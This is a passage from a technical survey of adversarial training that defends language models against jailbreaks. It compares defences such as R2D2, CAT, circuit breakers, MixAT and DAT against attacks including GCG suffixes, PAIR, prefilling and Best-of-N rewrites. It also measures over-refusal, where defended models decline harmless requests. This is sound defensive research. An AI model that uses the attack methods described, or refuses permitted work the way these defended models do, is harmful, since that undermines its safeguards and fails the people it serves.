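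Training on a fixed collection of attacks therefore works poorly. The network learns to handle those attacks, but a new search finds other images that it gets wrong. In the formula, the loss on a stored attack is only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so training can reduce that loss without lowering the maximum. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably defeats networks trained on attacks borrowed from similar networks.

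For adversarial training to work, the recomputed attack must also be strong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step instead of the several small ones that projected gradient descent (PGD) takes. At the usual limit on perturbation size, networks trained on FGSM attacks overfitted to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

Adversarial training gives only narrow robustness, even with strong, recomputed attacks. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training. Jain and colleagues add that an adaptive attacker would switch to a different kind of change, such as a large shift in color that exceeds the $\ell_p$ bound but leaves the object recognizable.

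### The current record on images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 network labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% correctly without an attack, 5.9 points more.

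The average loss is larger. Across the 98 networks that Bunzel compared at the 8/255 limit, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. The loss also grows on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ten most robust networks averaged 21 points below the best ordinary classifier.

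The gains since 2017 have taken a great deal of data and computation. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, and Robey describes accuracy under attack on new images peaking partway through training and then falling. More training images should reduce this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Because a ten-step attack is computed for each image, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The whole run took more than $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a fortieth of what they estimate was needed to train the language model LLaMA-7B, although classifying CIFAR-10 images is a far simpler task.

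Bartoldson and colleagues predict from a series of smaller runs that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation is used. They estimate that people also label only about 90% of these attacked images correctly, because some of the changes, though within the limit, alter what the picture seems to show. Part of the shortfall from perfect accuracy is therefore a flaw in the test. Reaching human performance with current methods would still take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

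### Obstacles in text

Two properties of image attacks make this kind of training possible, and text attacks have neither. The first is speed. GCG is far too slow to run from scratch in every training step. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that it takes 20 minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor (an A100) for a 7-billion-parameter model.

In image classification, every training image has an attacked version with a known correct answer, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. For a chat model, this is true only of harmful requests, which the model should refuse with or without an adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues point out that it is unclear what an attack on a harmless request would be, because the model should answer the request anyway and there is no refusal to prevent.

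The attacked prompts used in this training are all harmful requests, so the correct answer is always a refusal, and a model can get them all right by refusing everything. Jain and colleagues report that a model trained only on harmful prompts quickly learns to do this. An image classifier can't succeed by always giving the same answer, because its attacked training images have many different labels. The defender of a chat model has to add ordinary conversations to the training data and balance them against the harmful prompts.

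### Human-written prompts as a substitute

Jain and colleagues considered it infeasible to run GCG during training, so they used harmful prompts that people had written while testing Anthropic's models. They mixed these prompts with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset to fine-tune LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. In 20% of the training steps, they trained the model to answer a harmful prompt with a stock refusal.

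| Training | Plain harmful requests answered | With GCG suffix | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 95% | 96% | 48.5 |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0 |
| Harmful prompts added to a finished Alpaca model | 89% | 95% | 47.4 |

Training on the mixture made almost no difference to attacks with a suffix. But the models barely learned to refuse, and still answered around nine in ten plain harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training can protect a refusal against attack. It also lacked the essential part of the image method, because none of the training prompts came from a search against the model.

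Jain and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, training the model to refuse while raising its loss on a harmful answer supplied with each prompt. When 20% of the training steps used harmful prompts, the model mostly repeated "cannot" or "harm". At 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. Because these models were unusable, Jain and colleagues did not report robustness figures for them.

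### GCG in the training loop

In early 2024 Mazeika and colleagues returned to recomputing the attack during training, with a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). They reduced the computation by reusing suffixes. R2D2 maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, trains the model on the results and returns the prompts to the pool. The next search on the same prompt continues where the last one stopped. The model changes only a little between steps, so an old suffix is still a good starting point. The idea of reusing earlier work came from methods for speeding up adversarial training on images.

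Every 50 steps, R2D2 replaces a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts to keep the attacks varied. Over the 500 training steps, an average suffix gets about 40 steps of search, while Zou and colleagues used 500 search steps. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours. Searching from scratch for eight prompts in each training step, at 20 minutes per prompt, would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

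The model is trained on the sum of three losses. One is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations. The other two apply to the attack prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its suffix, $t$ is the compliant opening that GCG targets, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The first loss makes the compliant opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely.

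The form of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}$ may explain why this model did not degenerate as Jain and colleagues' did. Raising the ordinary loss on a harmful answer means lowering $\log p$, which has no lower limit. Reducing $p$ from one in a million to one in a trillion changes the loss as much as reducing it from 1 to one in a million, so training keeps lowering $p$ even when it is already tiny. By contrast, $-\log(1-p)$ is already down to 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so lowering $p$ further barely reduces the loss. The two experiments also differed in their base models and data, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

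### What R2D2 stopped

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral-7B and compared the result with Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from the same base but not trained to avoid harmful answers. The table also includes Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers trained it on several rounds of human-written attacks. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once. In the few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts from examples of earlier ones.

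| Attack success rate on HarmBench | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 resisted GCG run directly against it far better than any other model in the comparison. Its training also helped considerably against AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks, neither of which it had included, but helped little against PAIR and TAP. Llama-2, by contrast, resisted attacks in ordinary language much better than it resisted GCG. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

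In image classification, a defense that resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones may rely on obfuscated gradients. R2D2 fits this pattern because it resists GCG, which uses the model's gradients, better than PAIR and TAP, which use only its outputs. GCG also failed to reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, which is consistent with a stalled search. But GCG produces gibberish prompts while PAIR and TAP produce prose, so the pattern may only mean that robustness to one does not carry over to the other. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

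Other results suggest that R2D2 partly learned to recognize the suffix. HarmBench includes 100 requests that come with a supporting text, such as a profile of the person whom a misleading email should persuade. R2D2 complied with 48% of these requests when they had no suffix, but with only 21% when GCG had added one. Llama-2-7B complied with 3% without a suffix and 58% with one. If R2D2 had mainly become better at recognizing harmful requests, it should have refused the requests without a suffix at least as often as those with one.

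The effect on conversation quality was moderate. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned differently from the same base model, scored 6.5. MT-Bench does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and a model trained to refuse is most likely to do worse on those requests.

### Short suffixes against long ones

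Longer suffixes usually make stronger attacks if the attacker has enough compute for the search, but training on them takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that to defend against suffixes of length $M$, it is enough to train on suffixes whose length grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$, so defenders only have to double the training length when attackers quadruple the suffix length.

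Their proof concerns a much simpler model and task. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The weights $w$ are hidden, and the model has to predict the label of one further vector from the examples. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and may shift each of their vectors by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. This corresponds roughly to choosing the tokens of a suffix. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected error under the worst attack is, up to a constant factor, at most

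$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

Only the last term depends on the lengths, through the ratio in brackets. Doubling the attack length multiplies this term by 4, and doubling the training length divides it by 16.

The theorem assumes a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear parts, trained for an unlimited time from a specially chosen start. Training minimizes a simpler upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Both suffix lengths may grow at most in proportion to $N$, and $\epsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{d}$ to imitate a large vocabulary. The result is also only an upper bound. Keeping the ratio constant prevents this bound from growing with the attack, but the bound can still be very high because it contains a factor of $N^2$. Nothing in the setting corresponds to a refusal, so the proof motivates the rule for chat models but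 does not establish it.

Fu and colleagues therefore tested the rule on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with GCG suffixes of six lengths from 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG attacks, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30%, even for attacks with 120-token suffixes.

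This is good evidence that protection extends to suffixes several times longer than those in training. It is weaker evidence for the square-root relationship, because any quantity that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably correlate with success too. With other suffix attacks, the correlation held on some models but not others. In some of the cases where it didn't hold, training had already reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, but in others, such as BEAST on Llama-3-8B, attacks still succeeded up to half the time.

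Training Vicuna-7B took 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20 and 10.2 hours with 5, so a tenfold reduction in length only halved the time. Adversarial training reduced the quality of the models' answers. Fu and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because judges still preferred their answers over those of Davinci003 about half the time or more, but Davinci003 is an older OpenAI model and a low standard for models released in 2024.

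They also tried two attacks that use no suffix.

| Attack success rate | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both attacks use ordinary language, but only PAIR adapts to the model it is attacking, by rewriting its prompt after each refusal. DeepInception puts every request into much the same nested story, so a model that learns to refuse the story defeats the whole attack. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna stayed near 50%, about the same as on R2D2, and training on longer suffixes did not reduce it further. The square-root rule concerns suffix length, which is irrelevant to attacks written in sentences.

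Later work has mostly stopped searching for tokens during training. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) say this search is often impractical because it takes too much computation. They build instead on methods that alter the embeddings, where a gradient step is as easy as it is on an image.

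## Adversarial training on embeddings and internal states

Most of R2D2's training time went to searching for adversarial tokens. In 2024 several groups avoided this search by perturbing the model's embeddings or internal states instead of its text. Embeddings vary continuously, as pixel values do, so one backward pass gives the direction in which to move all of them, and about ten PGD steps are enough for the training attack.

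The attacked prompts no longer correspond to any text, so no user could type them. The method is useful only if a model that learns to resist these artificial prompts also resists real ones.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this with a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT). For a harmful request $x$, the attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token and looks for the change that makes a given harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely:

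$$\delta(x,\hat y) = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

On Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the limit $\epsilon$ was 5% of the length of an average embedding. Replacing a token with an unrelated one usually moves its embedding much further than that, so the attacks used in training do not include GCG's token changes. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the protection carries over to GCG.

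The defender then adjusts the model to minimize the sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward refusal}}\ +\ \underbrace{\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from harm}}\ \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

The refusal $y$ is always the same short apology. The pairs $(x_u, y_u)$ come from ordinary conversations, which make up seven eighths of the training data.

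The second loss has no lower limit, the same property that may have ruined Jain and colleagues' models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this loss tended to dominate training, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it reached extreme values. They therefore nearly switch the loss off once it falls below a cutoff. They also tried R2D2's alternative, $-\log(1-p)$, which levels off, but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful.

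A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the attacked model with $p_0$, the model before training, and minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This is zero when the refusal has gained exactly $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability relative to the harmful answer. At $\beta = 0.25$, the setting for most runs, the required gain is 2, or a factor of about 7.4 in relative probability. A larger gain raises the loss again, so minimizing the loss does not require pushing the harmful answer's probability toward zero.

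### The savings in computation

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes per attack in R2D2 and 20 in CAT. Their totals for the whole training run are 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for CAT, a ratio of about 700. The ratio of 299 that they report for the whole run compares R2D2 with CAPO.

These totals exaggerate the practical savings. They assume that R2D2 attacks 32 prompts in each training step, four times as many as Mazeika and colleagues described. Their R2D2 run took 128 processor-hours. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used CAT to train a model of the same size on the same type of processor in about 13 processor-hours. They estimated the cost at $20, compared with $192 for R2D2. A tenfold reduction still puts adversarial training within reach of a small research group.

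### What CAT stopped

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked five models with 40 HarmBench requests, so each success counts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Attack success rate, before → after CAT | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
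| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The protection carried over to GCG on every model. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same kind of training without the perturbations, GCG succeeded about as often as before, so the perturbations must have been responsible. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value (0.0075) implies that they compared only four models.

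Phi-3 and Mistral remained vulnerable to PAIR after CAT. The good result on Zephyr is doubtful because Dékány and colleagues measured a 42.5% PAIR success rate on the released model. CAT thus has much the same weakness as R2D2, though it does not train on gibberish suffixes.

Xhonneux and colleagues checked their attack by removing the limit $\epsilon$, and the unlimited attack broke every model. By the standards of image-classifier research this is reassuring, because failure would have suggested obfuscated gradients. The result also means that the harmful answers are still in the models.

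CAT made the models less useful. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51. Standard knowledge tests miss some of the damage from adversarial training because they usually omit the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. With the template included, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the undefended Zephyr refused none.

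Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the models had partly learned to refuse blunt commands, the style of most HarmBench requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, and the same change of tone also got it to comply with a harmful request.

### Perturbing internal activations

After the embeddings, a language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces new activations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs these activations. If $f$ stands for the layers up to some point and $g$ for the rest, an embedding attack changes the input to $f$, and LAT changes its output:

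$$g\big(f(x)+\delta\big)$$

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked the model's internal states because later layers represent more abstract features of the text. They suspected that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and hoped that an attack on the abstract features would reach those abilities. Their attack changes the internal states at four layers spread through the network, each with its own $\ell_2$ limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

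The attack's aim also differs from that of the image method, where any wrong label usually counts as a success. Earlier versions of LAT likewise pushed the model away from its desired answer in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues instead push the model toward a specific harmful answer, as CAT does. In their comparison, the older version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others, probably because most ways of spoiling a refusal produce nonsense rather than harmful content, so untargeted attacks often find failures that do not matter.

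Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a combination of refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and has the model continue, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. The combined training also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 63.8% to 61.3%. With refusal training alone, GCG succeeded 3.9% of the time, and PAIR and prefilling each succeeded about 14% of the time. The true success rates may be lower, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge called harmful were not.

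On Llama-2-7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used about one thirty-sixth as much processor time. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand, but found it relatively difficult.

### Redirecting harmful states

Circuit breakers differ most from the image method, because the training uses no attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but that the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it. They train the model so that these states no longer lead to a usable answer.

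The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same text. Let $r_0$ be the activations of the copy and $r$ those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r\cdot r_0}{\|r\|_2\,\|r_0\|_2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|r-r_0\|_2.$$

The first loss, which handles rerouting, applies to harmful text. It is the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations, which is 1 at the start, when the models are identical, and 0 once the activations are perpendicular. The second loss applies to ordinary conversations and keeps the activations where they were. At first all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and by the end of training the two losses count equally. When the method works, a model that starts writing a harmful answer typically breaks off or becomes incoherent.

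A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the states that the defender wants to change. For such models, Zou and colleagues delete the request from each training example and keep only the harmful answer. They also add refusals to the ordinary data so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

No image defense could work this way, because every label is correct for some pictures, so an image classifier has no output that it should never give. Like the classifiers that check a chat model's answers, circuit breakers target outputs the model should never give, but their check is part of the model.

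The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. The embedding attack changes the embeddings of the prompt directly, as in CAT.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
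| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3. The balance between safety and usefulness was much better than R2D2's, particularly against PAIR.

The circuit breaker evaluation used the standard attacks from HarmBench. Most of them try to get the model to begin a compliant answer, but a circuit breaker is meant to act after that point. An attacker who knows about the defense would choose a different goal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke the defense in their 2025 retest.

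### Starting from a paraphrase

CAT's weakness against PAIR suggests that small changes around a blunt command do not reach the region where a persuasive rewording of it lies. Dékány and colleagues therefore move the starting point. In MixAT, another language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the attack then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$, the attacks in training have the form

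$$x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Half of MixAT's training batches use rewritten prompts, and the other half use plain ones. Rewriting the prompts costs less than a dollar per training run, and MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it needed fewer steps.

Dékány and colleagues tested 40 HarmBench requests with seven kinds of attack, including simply sending the request unchanged. They counted a request as broken if any of the seven succeeded. This measure is stricter than an average success rate, since different attacks tend to succeed on different requests and an attacker can try them all.

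| Requests broken by at least one attack | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| CAT | 70% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% | 7.5% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5% | 15% | 5% | – |

Neither part of the method works well alone. On Zephyr, GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests after training on rewritten prompts without perturbing them, and persuasive rewordings still succeeded on 40% after CAT. Alternating between the two types of training reduced the share of requests broken to 22.5%, lower than with either alone, and combining them in the same prompt reduced it further. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples also helped, but raised the cost on Zephyr from about $11 to $80.

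Dékány and colleagues also tried computing all the attacks in advance, on the undefended model. The share of requests on which an attack succeeded then roughly doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. Mądry and colleagues' rule that attacks must be updated as the model trains therefore also holds for text.

The other methods did worse in this test than in their own papers. For 40% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. That figure was 67.5% when Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the published code.

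MixAT's main drawback is over-refusal. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The undefended models answered 98% to 99% of them. With MixAT, Zephyr still answered 74%, but the other three models answered between 40% and 47%. With CAT, all four models answered between 42% and 52%.

### Too few kinds of prompt

Even models with good results against GCG and PAIR may answer a harmful request that someone has put in the past tense or translated into a less common language. Such a prompt involves no optimization against the model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this weakness to the outer part of the min-max objective. Ideally, training would minimize

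$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of all the prompts and answers that occur in natural language. In practice the average runs over a small, fixed set of training prompts. Earlier methods had concentrated on the maximum in the brackets. They covered the neighborhood of each training prompt well but included too few kinds of prompt.

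Image classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. Their training images resemble the test images, but adding more still helps. One of the best CIFAR-10 results used 300 million synthetic images. Hu and colleagues apply a similar remedy to text by generating new training prompts with a diffusion model.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce an answer to a prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. A text diffusion model can fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so it can take the beginning of a harmful answer and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Hu and colleagues did this with LLaDA, generating 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. They tried every prompt on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 per behavior whose answers were most harmful. Then they ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts with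 a fixed number of steps but no limit on perturbation size. They call the result Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT).

A theorem is meant to justify the use of generated prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the natural prompts for a harmful answer and the generated ones. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Then

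$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\right| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average over generated prompts. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the two averages could differ by at most a tenth of the loss's full range. But nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution again. The theorem explains why a better generator should help without showing that this one is good enough.

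The test used 100 behaviors from JailbreakBench and five attacks. Best-of-N makes many random changes to the spelling and layout of a prompt and keeps any version that works. The direct attack repeats the plain request many times. The diffusion attack uses prompts that a text diffusion model wrote to fit the harmful answer. The figures in the table are for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Diffusion | Any of the five | XSTest answered |
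|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

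CAT cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%, but prompts from a diffusion model still succeeded on 88% of the behaviors. DAT reduced the share of behaviors on which at least one attack succeeded to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, that share was 18% with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with CAT.

The second-to-last row supports the diagnosis. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing their embeddings protected well against the diffusion attack but left Best-of-N at 88%. CAT, which perturbs embeddings around too few prompts, protects against Best-of-N but not against the diffusion attack.

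In a separate experiment, training on 16 generated prompts per behavior instead of 1 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The prompts also had to be effective. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 weakest candidates for each behavior, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on one good prompt.

DAT lowered the share of XSTest requests that Llama-3 answered from 66% to 46%. CAT lowered it by the same amount, so the new prompts caused no visible further drop. Circuit breakers seem to avoid the drop, but their training data included XSTest.

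None of the five attacks was designed specifically for DAT. GCG and PAIR searched against the defended model, but with their usual methods. Most of DAT's advantage over CAT and MixAT comes from the diffusion attack, which draws its prompts from the same kind of generator as DAT's training data, although for different behaviors. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to CAT and MixAT. The main results also leave out the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work.

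### Giving more weight to the hardest attacks

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all minimize the average loss over the attacks in a batch, so many easy examples can outweigh one that the model fails badly. Zhang and colleagues change only this averaging step, in a method called WARDEN (May 2026). It trains on the worst average that anyone could obtain by shifting weight between the examples, within a limit $\epsilon$ on how far the weights may move from equal. They show that this is the same as minimizing

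$$\lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right]$$

over both the model's parameters and $\lambda \ge 0$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one attacked example and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Each example counts in proportion to $\exp(\mathcal{L}/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Take four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, the hardest example receives 33% of the weight, not much more than an equal share. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1, it receives 95%.

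WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable to many attacks. On Mistral-7B, CAPO's average attack success rate fell from 44% to 21%, and CAT's fell from 10% to 6%. MixAT had little room for improvement, and its rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 3.1% to 1.3%.

WARDEN's performance depends heavily on how it sets $\lambda$. Recomputing the best value at every step gave the 21% on Mistral, learning it gradually gave 37% to 39%, and keeping it fixed gave 54%, which was worse than CAPO without WARDEN. Setting the limit $\epsilon$ too high also hurt performance, probably because a few extreme examples then dominated training.

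Some of the improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's attack success rate from 23% to 12%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut CAT's attack success rate from 6% to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Another version still answered all the harmless requests but cut the attack success rate only to 4.5%.

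The test covered 40 HarmBench requests and four attacks: plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. It did not include PAIR or prompts from a diffusion model, the attacks against which CAT had performed worst. Giving more weight to difficult examples cannot add new kinds of prompt to the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

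### Learning to turn back

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) retested the released DAT models with its own versions of the attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of behaviors for Qwen2.5-14B and 47% for Llama-3-8B, up from the 18% and 36% that Hu and colleagues had reported. The increase came from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% and 38% of behaviors instead of 0% and 8%. This version of PAIR was also much stronger on undefended models, so the original test had probably underestimated the attack.

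Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that the DAT-trained Qwen model gave the same one-sentence refusal in 99.7% of 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests. When they prefilled the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the model no longer refused directly and mostly stopped early or repeated a token. DAT had made one refusal extremely likely at the start of an answer but had taught the model little about what to do later.

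Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), uses two copies of the same model. The "student" receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The "teacher", which stays frozen during each round, receives the original request without the attack and, on Llama, an instruction to refuse it. At every token of the student's answer, training compares what the two would write next:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

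Here $p$ is the student's distribution over the next token and $q$ is the teacher's, given the same answer so far. The sum is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that has low probability under the teacher. If the student is halfway through a harmful answer and the teacher would break off at that point, the student learns to break off too. Only answers that a judge model rates as harmful count toward this loss. A second loss compares the copies on harmless prompts, to keep the student close to its original behavior.

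Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of turning back, meaning that the model eventually refuses after a given beginning of an answer. If $r_S$ and $r_T$ are these probabilities for the student and the teacher, and $K$ is the expected sum of the divergences over the rest of the answer, then

$$|r_S - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

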